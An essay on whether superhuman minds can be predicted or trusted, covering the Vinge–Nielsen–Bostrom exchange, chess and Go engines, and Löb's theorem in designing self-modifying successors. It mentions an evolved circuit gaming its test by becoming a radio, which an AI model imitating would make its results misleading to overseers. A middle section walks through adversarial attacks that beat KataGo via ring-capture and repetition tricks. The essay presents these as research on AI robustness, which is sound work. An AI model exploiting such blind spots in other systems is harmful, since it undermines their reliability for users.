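Some predictions need no information about an agent's goals. In the 1998 exchange with Vinge, Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and said that prediction requires only giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a very high chance.

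By that standard, he thought it ridiculous to say that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by superhuman machines. At the very least, they could exclude some possibilities. His first example came from special relativity. If anyone could signal faster than light, they could also send messages back in time, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible. If so, a superhuman mind created on Earth in 2045 could not affect anything near Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light years away, before 2049.

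Nielsen's second example was more surprising, because the limit followed from facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. In 1982, two groups noticed that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that can copy any unknown quantum state. Suppose such a machine turned state A into AA and state B into BB. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine would have to turn the combined state A + B into AA + BB. But two copies of A + B would be (A + B)(A + B), or AA + AB + BA + BB. A machine that copies A and B must therefore fail on their combination. Since this limit went unnoticed for decades, present-day theories may contain others that are still unknown.

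Nielsen took his third example from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. If the description labels the gates with 300-bit numbers, the circuit can have about 10^90 gates, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen wrote that computer scientists had proved that neither classical nor quantum computers could solve this problem efficiently. The proof holds for ordinary deterministic computers, but he overstated it for quantum computers. Nobody has ruled out an efficient quantum method, although few researchers expect one.

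Chaos also limits prediction. According to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until much larger motions become unpredictable, however intelligent the predictor is. People can therefore expect even superhuman minds to fail at some long-range forecasts.

Arguments from limits depend only on the theory being correct, not on what an agent wants or how clever it is. Nielsen was highly confident in relativity, but not certain of it. Such arguments help predict very little that people care about, since an agent that can't travel faster than light could still cure every disease or kill everyone. Nielsen admitted that the constraints he had described were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. He noted that forecasts about these are already poor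 in a world run by humans.

### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom thought that people could predict more than this, because they will choose what the first superintelligence wants. In the same exchange, he argued that advanced technology would give superintelligent minds a great ability to make the world fit their values. A forecaster should therefore predict where the world will end up by asking what those minds will value, and the best guide to that is their creators' values.

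Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. He suggested listing the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Each value has an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. Once events are on the track towards an attractor, they continue until they reach it. If pleasure were the dominant value, for example, the superintelligence would gradually arrange the matter in its part of space to produce as much pleasure as possible.

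This applies the airport argument to the whole future, which requires much stronger assumptions. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would never change its most fundamental values. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but thought it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. If serious mistakes are common, a list of what influential people value could leave out the track the world takes.

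The hypothesis also assumes that the superintelligence would be free to act on its values. The philosopher Max More, another participant, argued that even a greatly superhuman mind would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. If several powerful agents had to bargain, they might settle on a compromise that was not the attractor for any of them. Bostrom suspected there might be no competing agents, but if there were, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Nielsen gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president, and doubted that very intelligent minds would necessarily try to dominate.

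A forecast of this kind depends on being right about the agent's goal, its competence and its freedom to act. If a forecaster is 90% sure of each, and the three are independent, she can be only about 73% sure of them all. If she is 50% sure of each, this falls to about 12%.

Even a correct forecast would leave out most of the detail. Bostrom accepted that it might be hard to calculate which physical structures would contain the most pleasure. The hypothesis describes only where a track ends, so it doesn't predict what would happen to the people alive during the transition. Because of instrumental convergence, minds on very different tracks might also all begin by gathering energy and materials, so observers might not be able to tell from the early years which track they were on.

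### The strong event-horizon thesis

The strong event-horizon thesis, taken literally, is false if even one of Nielsen's limits holds, because people can then judge some futures much less likely than others.

If people know an agent's goal, and the agent is free to pursue it, a larger gap in intelligence makes the result easier to predict. A spectator can be more confident about the result of a game between chess players rated 800 points apart than about one between equals. This is a problem for the premise of Vinge's event horizon, that only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do.

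A defender of the thesis could reasonably reply that, unlike in chess, people may have no idea what a superhuman mind wants. But then prediction is hard mainly because the goal is unknown. A passenger who has no idea where a stranger wants to go can't predict the destination, whether the stranger drives well or badly.

Intelligence can still add to the uncertainty, because a more capable agent can bring about more outcomes. A stranger whose destination is unknown could travel much farther by evening with an aeroplane than with a bicycle, so there are more places they might be. Similarly, if people don't know what a superhuman mind wants, they have to consider a much wider range of results than they would for a human with the same unknown goal.

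## How well do people predict machines that already outperform them?

Chess engines have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years, and Go programs for about ten, so researchers can now check the arguments about Deep Blue against real games. Predicting a machine's next move, predicting whether it will win, and understanding its play afterwards are separate skills, and the evidence on each is quite different.

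### How often people choose the engine's move

The simplest measure of move prediction is how often a person plays the move an engine would have chosen. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. About 40% matched. The data cover the first 60 moves of each game, or 30 for each player, so a typical professional differed from KataGo about 18 times in that part of the game.

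That is far more than one miss per game, the most that the argument about Deep Blue could guarantee. But these professionals were trying to win, not to predict KataGo, and most of them played before it existed. Someone who had studied KataGo's games and tried to guess its moves might do better than 40%, and some of the mismatches must be between equally good moves.

The figures for chess are similar. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested versions of the engine Stockfish that searched between 1 and 15 half-moves ahead, and found that they matched human moves between 33% and 41% of the time. The match rate was lower at five half-moves than at one, but highest at fifteen. This fits poorly with Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, which implies that the match rate should fall steadily as the engine becomes stronger relative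 to the players.

The share of a grandmaster's moves that match an engine's is harder to interpret, because it depends heavily on the positions she gets. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, analysed 701,619 tournament moves and found that people steer games into positions with fewer reasonable moves than engines do. When only one move avoids a quick defeat, the engine and most strong players will find it. A player who matches an engine on 60% of her moves in a game with many such positions could therefore show less insight into the engine's choices than one who matches it on 40% in a game with few.

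Memory also raises match rates. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that all elite chess players prepare with engines, so they commonly know the engines' top moves. Match rates also depend on how matches are counted. ChessBase, which makes chess software, offers a statistic called Engine Correlation that counts a move as a match if any of several engines would have chosen it. In its example, five of a player's moves match Stockfish, but seven match at least one top engine.

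People may be better at judging an engine's suggestions than at predicting them. In "freestyle" chess tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, people could consult as many engines as they liked before choosing each move themselves. From the quality of the moves, Regan and colleagues estimated that the best of these teams played at a rating of about 3106, against 2985 for leading engines of the time playing alone. The people were adding something, at least in long games (the difference roughly halves when moves after move 60 are excluded). By 2013 the best engines had reached about 3083 without help, too close to the teams' rating to tell the two apart.

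### Move 37 and move 78

The best-known machine move that people failed to predict is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in March 2016. It surprised Lee and the commentators. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of the program, says in a statement published by the Barbican Centre that no experienced human would have played it. He adds that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player choosing it.

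That number is AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to play Move 37, though people often quote it as a measure of how unpredictable AlphaGo was. It came from a neural network trained on human games, which estimated this probability for every legal move. AlphaGo's search used those estimates to choose which moves to examine first, then estimated how often each one led to a win. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey explains that the move must have had a very high estimated win rate to overcome such a low probability of human play.

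A probability of one in ten thousand is also less remarkable than it sounds. After 36 moves without a capture, a Go board has 325 empty points, and most are bad places to play. If 200 of them each had a one in ten thousand chance, a human would play on one of those 200 about once in fifty such positions. A beginner could play a move that unlikely at any time. Move 37 was remarkable because it was unlikely and good, and nobody could tell from its probability that it was good.

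In the fourth game, Lee surprised AlphaGo with move 78, which many professionals called the "divine move". AlphaGo had also estimated its probability at about one in ten thousand. The program replied badly and lost, and DeepMind later patched the weakness. Vinge's Principle, that weaker agents can't predict stronger ones, doesn't rule out a weaker player surprising a stronger one, as Lee did. So an observer who knew only that one player had surprised the other couldn't tell which was stronger.

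Even a copy of AlphaGo might not have predicted move 37. Bailey points out that AlphaGo's search relied partly on chance, both in choosing which continuations to examine and in playing some of them out to the end. So the same program might have chosen differently in the same position, though it probably would have played move 37 most of the time if that was clearly the best option it found.

### Predicting who will win

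Lee expected to beat AlphaGo. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, he initially predicted a "landslide". He lost four games out of five.

Experts on computer chess had made similar mistakes. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes forecasts from two 1990 papers. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that making engines search deeper, without giving them more chess knowledge, would not produce world-championship play in the foreseeable future. The builders of Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, expected a search of 14 or 15 half-moves to reach a rating of 3400, far above any human. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts. Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, was an author of both papers.

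These forecasters were trying to predict when a machine would overtake people, or whether it already had. That is much harder than predicting the winner once the machine has years of results. By 2022 KataGo had those results and played far beyond the human range. The theory of outcome confidence would have justified betting on it against any human, but that bet would have been wrong.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

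The attacking program beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring, a trick that an amateur would recognise. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often its estimate fell only one move before the capture. The attacking program was otherwise poor at Go, and human amateurs could beat it.

The Elo formula gives nonsense here. A score of 97.3% implies that the attacker should be rated about 620 points above KataGo, which would make it the best Go player in the world. The formula depends on strength lying roughly on a single scale, so that anyone who reliably beats KataGo should also beat the people KataGo beats. KataGo's record showed how it did against opponents trying to play good Go, but was a poor guide to how it would do against one trying to confuse it.

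The attacker relied on predicting its opponent. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position, so during its search it sampled KataGo's likely replies from that network. The predictions were only approximate because they mostly ignored the search KataGo would do before choosing a move, but they were good enough. Earlier it seemed that someone with a copy of a stronger player could use it to play equally well. They can also use it to look for positions that the stronger player misjudges, as Wang and colleagues did.

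A person could then carry out the attack without any copy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people used the same attack against several other leading programs.

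This is consistent with Vinge's Principle, because the expert didn't need to know KataGo's exact moves, only that it would fail to rescue the ring in time. But it shows that the principle gives a stronger agent little protection. A weaker player who can predict one recurring mistake may be able to win nearly every game, even if they can predict almost nothing else the agent does.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then retrained the attacker against defended versions from December 2023 and May 2024. It won 56% of games against the May version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also found a different attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because of the rule against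 repeating a position. That attacker won 91% of its games against the December version, with KataGo searching less but still playing at a superhuman level.

Tseng and colleagues tried two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender won nearly all its games against the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of search. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a quite different one, which was also vulnerable to ring attacks. People find the variations on the ring about equally easy to handle, but the programs seem to have learned each variation separately, without learning what they have in common.

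KataGo's blind spot doesn't show that a general superhuman mind would have a similar one. The attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats, whereas a mind that was better than people at all kinds of thinking might lose to the trick once and then work out why. On the other hand, Go should be one of the easiest places to avoid such weaknesses, because the rules are simple and KataGo had practised against a strong opponent, itself, throughout its training. Many professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for three years, apparently without noticing the problem. So a long record of success in ordinary conditions is weaker evidence than it looks that a system has no such weakness, in Go and probably elsewhere.

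### Learning from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn to understand moves they would not have predicted. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing only against itself.

The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's neural network that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They called these patterns concepts and kept only those that were both new and teachable. A concept was new if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and teachable if another AI agent could learn it from examples and then solve similar positions better.

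Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and future world champion Dommaraju Gukesh, then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts. Afterward they studied AlphaZero's answers, with some of its calculations, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
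|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from small samples. The first three grandmasters seem to have had 12 positions at each stage and the fourth 16, so together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth improved by only one position. The study had no control group that solved both sets of positions without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the second set.

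In one example, the grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so in one line White could later give up the queen and still stand better. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and correctly explained what it did. This grandmaster had solved none of the four positions for that concept before studying it, and solved two of four afterwards.

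Another concept, which involved valuing space and active pieces over recovering a lost pawn, didn't get across. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position before studying the concept, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a later position. Schut and colleagues suggest that people may weigh these factors differently, for example by giving more priority to the king's safety. The researchers also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

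This study is good evidence for Hanson's view that people can learn concepts from a mind that outperforms them. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers selected the teachable ones. The students were also some of the best chess players in the world, and people have studied chess for centuries. If a superhuman mind worked on a subject that humans had barely begun to study, there might be nobody as well prepared to learn from it.

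### What Go professionals picked up

The Go records let researchers look for learning on a much larger scale. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to estimate how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. By this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

The researchers checked in several ways whether players had just memorised the machines' moves. They removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. They looked at moves 21 to 60, when nearly every game has reached a position new to the records, and found improvement up to about move 50. Players' replies had also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be no help.

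The professionals had also become more original, departing from known games earlier. Before 2016, the first move that made a game differ from all earlier recorded games lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than a familiar move did. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.09 points.

The timing suggests that superhuman programs caused the change, but this is not an experiment, and better training methods could have arrived at the same time. Professionals also probably learned from KataGo or a closely related program, and KataGo produced the scores. Their scores would therefore have risen even if they had adopted the programs' mistaken evaluations along with the good ones.

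In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied the style, rather than the quality, of professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly the different fights on a board depend on each other. They added a stone at a random empty point, used KataGo to estimate how the expected ownership of each area changed, and repeated this many times. They treated areas that tended to change together as linked. Their measure of "strategic tension" was the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix of links, which is high when one move can affect many areas at once.

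Professional Go games after 2016 had more tension than earlier ones, closer to the level in games by Leela Zero, a strong Go program. But the rise began after 2008, when the best programs were still weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't have started it. For most of the game, random moves produced more tension than professionals' moves did, so high tension isn't in itself a sign of skill.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. In evenly balanced positions, human error rates still rose steadily through the later part of the middlegame, while those of a group of tournament engines seemed to stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to enter the kinds of positions that engines enter, but they don't play them as well, as one would expect if they had absorbed some general principles but couldn't match the engines' calculation.

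### Answers that people can check

In some chess endgames, people can compare their moves with perfect play. Computers have built tables of the best move in every position with up to seven pieces by listing all the positions and working backwards from checkmate. According to Regan, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used an early table of this kind to challenge the American grandmaster Walter Browne in 1978.

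Browne, a chess expert, had a king and queen against a king and rook, which is a win with correct play, and 50 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. He expected to win, and like everyone else he believed that the defender had to keep the rook close to the king. Thompson's program often moved it far away instead, and Browne failed to win in time. He studied the endgame at length, tried again, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

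Some of the larger tables may be beyond this kind of learning. One forced win with seven pieces takes 545 moves. Regan says the winning method in many six-piece positions is so subtle that people think no human could carry it out. The seven-piece tables fill 140 terabytes, although the rules that generate them would fit on a postcard. Anyone can check an entry by comparing it with the entries for the positions one move later, and can therefore be sure that a position is won, and know the right move, without knowing why it works.

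In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether a short set of equations was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians failed to settle the question for six decades. In 1996 a program written by William McCune found a proof after about eight days of computing. People could check the proof line by line but got little sense of why the result was true, and the mathematician Louis Kauffman later rewrote it to make it easier to follow. The program could search through far more combinations of symbols than the mathematicians who had failed, and that was enough to produce something none of them had foreseen, even though the program was not more intelligent than they were in any general sense.

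A proof can also be too long for anyone to read with confidence. Proof software such as Lean can check every step against a small set of logical rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the assumptions, no matter what wrote the proof or how strange it looks. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Even if a machine has been right many times before, a competent reader or such software must check each new proof to verify it.

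Checking works this well because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. If a superhuman mind proposed a new tax system, nobody could run a program to confirm that it was good. People would have to predict its effects or try it out, so their success at checking unexpected theorems is weak evidence of how well they could check unexpected policies.

### Guessing what a language model can do

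People who use language models rarely care about the exact words of an answer, but they do need to predict whether it will be right. Chess players can rely on a rating for this, but a language model does so many different tasks that no single number covers them all. Users normally try a few questions and generalise from the results.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) presents 18,972 examples of how people's beliefs about a model's performance on one question changed when they learned how it had done on another. The questions came from 79 tasks. The researchers trained programs to predict which questions would change people's minds, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, did this better than larger and more recent ones. People's expectations are therefore regular enough for a fairly simple program to learn, although a program that learns them does not necessarily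 predict what the model can do.

Generalising from one ability to another works well with people. Someone who watches a colleague solve a hard algebra problem can safely assume that the colleague can add. The same assumption can fail with a language model, which may have an unusual mixture of strengths, and people may make it more often when a model impresses them. Suppose an older model can do 60 tasks out of 100. Its users don't trust it, so they give it only 30 tasks, and it gets 28 right. A newer model can do 80 of the 100. Its users are impressed and give it 70 tasks, and it gets 56 right. The newer model does twice as much useful work, but its users get 14 failures they didn't expect, instead of 2.

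If a mind exceeded the best humans at every kind of thinking, nobody would have to ask which tasks it could do better than a person, but people would still need to know where it could fail, because "better" usually means better on average. KataGo was far better at Go on average than any human, and its users would still have needed to know that it misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones.

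## How can an agent trust a smarter successor whose actions it cannot foresee?

Vingean reflection means reasoning about whether to trust an agent without knowing its exact future actions. Deep Blue's programmers did this when they let it play Kasparov. They knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win and was good at it. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* describes even deciding to think for another minute as a mild case. A chess player can't know her next thoughts before she has them, but she wouldn't keep thinking if she expected those thoughts to help her lose.

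Researchers have mostly studied a harder case, an AI system that designs its own successor or rewrites its own code. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its impact depends entirely on whether the original system reasoned correctly about the modifications. People who build an AI smarter than themselves have much the same problem, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) groups both problems under "robust delegation".

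### Approving actions without listing them

The standard theory of rational choice tells an agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To calculate this for switching on a successor, the agent would normally work out what the successor would do in every situation it might meet. If the successor had to make ten choices with 20 options each, there would be about ten trillion sequences to compare. A parent that could do all this would already know the successor's every action, so the successor wouldn't be smarter. For this reason Fallenstein and Soares, in a paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), say that expected utility maximisation fails to reflect Vinge's Principle. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked.)

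The parent therefore needs a general statement about the successor's actions. Arbital's rule is that the successor's sensory information, internal state and actions "should only appear inside quantifiers", which are phrases such as "for every" or "there is".

For example, suppose an operating system can replace its own code but must never damage one particular file. To prove the statement "the new version will run command 4,071, which is safe for the file," the old version would have to predict what the new version will do. In the statement "for every command c, if the new version runs c, then c is safe for the file," c is only a placeholder. If the new version contained a filter that blocked every command that touches the file, the old version could prove this second statement without predicting which commands the new version will run.

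Such a filter is easy to verify because it does the same simple check every time. But it would also block harmless commands, such as one that moves the file during a repair and then puts it back. A smarter successor would be more useful if it could run any command it had worked out was safe. Soares and Fallenstein similarly contrast a military drone with a machine general. Existing methods might verify that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a war has to invent strategies, and nobody could list the acceptable ones beforehand.

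### What the parent would have to prove

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 with a very simple kind of agent. It takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T (a set of axioms and rules for proving statements) that the action will achieve its goal. They called these tiling agents because each can create a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

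Write G for the goal, b → G for "if the agent does b, then G", and □X for "T proves X". Suppose the parent is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T. The parent's reasoning would go like this:

1. For every action b, if the successor does b, then □(b → G), because the successor acts only on proofs.
2. For every action b, if □(b → G), then b → G, because whatever T proves is true.
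3. So for every action b, if the successor does b, then G.

The argument mentions b only inside quantifiers, so it satisfies Vinge's Principle. The parent can prove the first line by reading the successor's code. It can't prove the second, even though it already relies on T for everything it does, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X. In symbols, where T ⊢ X means that T proves X:

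if T ⊢ (□X → X), then T ⊢ X.

It holds for any consistent or inconsistent system that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then X". Gödel had shown how to build sentences that refer to their own provability in this way. Assume that T ⊢ (□X → X). Then:

1. If T proves L, T can also confirm that it has proved L. Since L says that X follows from this, T proves X. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so T ⊢ (□L → □X).
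2. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ (□L → X).
3. That is exactly what L says, so T ⊢ L.
4. T can confirm that it has just proved L, so T ⊢ □L.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give T ⊢ X.

Suppose the operating system could prove the statement it needs: for every command c, if T proves that c is safe, then c is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every command is safe, including the one that deletes the file. A system that trusts its own proofs in this general way is therefore unreliable. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

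*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle beyond theorem-proving machines, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this.

### A ladder of weaker systems

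The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. A parent using T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, since Löb's theorem only stops a system from proving that its own proofs can be trusted. But that successor can't approve another agent that uses T₀. If the first agent starts with T₁₀₀, built by repeating the same step a hundred times, the chain of successors ends after a hundred generations.

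This is an odd result, because each generation is supposed to be smarter than the last. The later agents lose the ability to justify trust in their successors, but they needn't be worse at practical tasks, since they could have faster hardware and better ways of searching for proofs.

An agent that never builds anything has a similar problem, because its own future self also uses T. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, calls this the AI suicide problem. An agent with a strict safety rule can't prove that it will still be safe tomorrow, so it may prefer to destroy itself.

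### Ways round the obstacle

Herreshoff found an endless chain of systems in which each can prove that the next is trustworthy, and none falls below a fixed level of strength. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem because no system in the chain proves its own trustworthiness. One drawback of this "waterfall", as the chain became known, is that an agent has to rewrite itself at every step to remain trustworthy to its earlier self.

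A more serious problem is the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent's goal is for someone to press a button at some point. Today it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Tomorrow the successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button. A later version, the consistency waterfall, avoids the paradox but still requires all the rewriting.

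Another solution, model polymorphism, lets every generation use the same written rules. Put simply, the rules contain a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. If κ is above zero and the system proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude the same statement about κ − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the agent concludes slightly less than the system proved.

Suppose the operating system's goal is to keep the file safe for the next κ steps. Its successor takes over one step later and acts only if it can prove that the file will be safe for κ steps from then. The parent can conclude that the file will be safe for κ − 1 of those steps. Adding the step before the handover gives the κ steps the parent needed. This also solves the button problem. Since κ might be zero, the agent can't prove that a successor will press the button in time, so it has to press the button itself.

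The drawback appears when the agent meets an exact copy of itself that has already worked out what to do in the same situation. Copying the answer would save a lot of calculation. But the copy's proof covers the next κ steps, and the agent may rely on it for only κ − 1, one fewer than its goal requires. *Vingean Reflection* describes this as trusting copies about future decisions but not about the current one.

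These agents can't fully trust even their own notes. If an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later, it can conclude that T proves the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that an agent that knows T proves X should be willing to act as if X were true, without adding X to its beliefs. This lets the agent use its notebook, but not approve a successor.

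Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also considers letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent would only have to decide whether to accept particular conclusions, which is easier than giving general permission. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The first agent would remain a bottleneck, since a second agent that can only give advice can't run things by itself.

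### Probabilities instead of proofs

Real agents are rarely certain of anything important, so probability seems a natural replacement for proof. Ordinary probability theory already gives a reasoner some trust in her future beliefs. If a forecaster thinks tomorrow's evidence is equally likely to move her estimate of the chance of rain to 90% or to 30%, her estimate today should be 60%. But this assumes she is logically omniscient, meaning that she already knows everything that follows from her beliefs. An agent that will be smarter tomorrow because it has thought for longer doesn't fit that assumption.

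Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI removed the assumption in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones not yet proved or refuted, and revises those probabilities as it thinks. They behave like prices in a betting market, where a ticket on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The reasoner must set prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the reasoner kept making a mistake that a fairly simple program could detect, a trader could profit from it forever, so the reasoner has to stop making it.

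This condition is enough for a kind of self-trust. If Eₙ(X) is the reasoner's expectation of a quantity X on day n, and m is a later day, then Eₙ(X) and Eₙ(Eₘ(X)) become arbitrarily close as n grows. So the reasoner doesn't expect its later self to be wrong in any particular direction. It can defer to its later self without knowing what that self will believe, which is what Vingean reflection requires.

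The reasoner can't trust its future self completely, though. Consider the sentence "on day m, the reasoner will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the reasoner learned today that the future probability would be 50% or higher, it should conclude that the sentence is false. If it learned that the probability would be lower, it should conclude that the sentence is true. In both cases, it would be wrong to adopt its future self's opinion. The self-trust theorem avoids this problem by giving the reasoner only limited-precision access to its future beliefs, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains. The sentence's future probability can then be so close to 50% that the reasoner can't tell whether it is below 50%.

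Logical induction improves on earlier probabilistic approaches because it makes trust in a better-informed future self precise and consistent. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the Gödelian obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics, and a proposal by Paul Christiano was subject to its own form of the procrastination paradox.

It is still far from a way to approve a successor. The guarantees hold in the limit, so they don't show how reliable the reasoner's self-trust is at any particular time. The known algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also cover a reasoner's trust in a later stage of the same procedure, whereas a parent may need to judge a successor with a completely different design. Finally, the theorem is about beliefs, and a successor with excellent beliefs could still pursue the wrong goal.

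### Do real designers need proofs?

Engineers normally decide whether to trust a machine by testing it. Bill Hibbard noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic-based systems to statistical learning. That shift makes agents that act only on proofs look like a poor model of anything people will build.

Experts made the same objection when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked them to assess MIRI's work. In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer expected future systems to be "trained to reason well", which would make their reliability an empirical question. The reviewer also thought the obstacle would probably disappear for probabilistic reasoners that judged their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. Another reviewer would simply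 have used the ladder of weaker systems, with as many generations as needed.

Some of the reviewers assessed work that had built such a ladder in HOL, a logic used by proof-checking software. One considered it an important milestone but noted that nobody had yet used it to verify a program that updates itself.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that people most likely won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't have the same trouble with self-reference. He said MIRI wasn't planning to run theorem-proving agents, so picking a large number of generations would miss the point. The researchers were asking how to design a trustworthy system even with a computer the size of Jupiter, and had noticed that the best existing models of abstract reasoning failed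 when applied to themselves.

He also argued that if heuristics approximate a method that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. That doesn't seem to follow, because an approximation can succeed by leaving out the feature that caused the trouble, as logical induction does when it gives up exact knowledge of its future beliefs. People also trust what they wrote in their own notebooks without having overcome the obstacle that Löb's theorem raises.

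The case against relying on tests alone is stronger. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This passed the test but would presumably have failed in a room without computers. More recently, years of ordinary use didn't reveal KataGo's weakness with rings of stones.

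Small errors also add up over a long chain of successors. If each approval is 99.9% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through a thousand approvals without a mistake is only about 37%. That is a good reason to want something better than ordinary testing, though that need not be proof. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, a question Löb's theorem can't settle.

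### Work in 2025 and 2026

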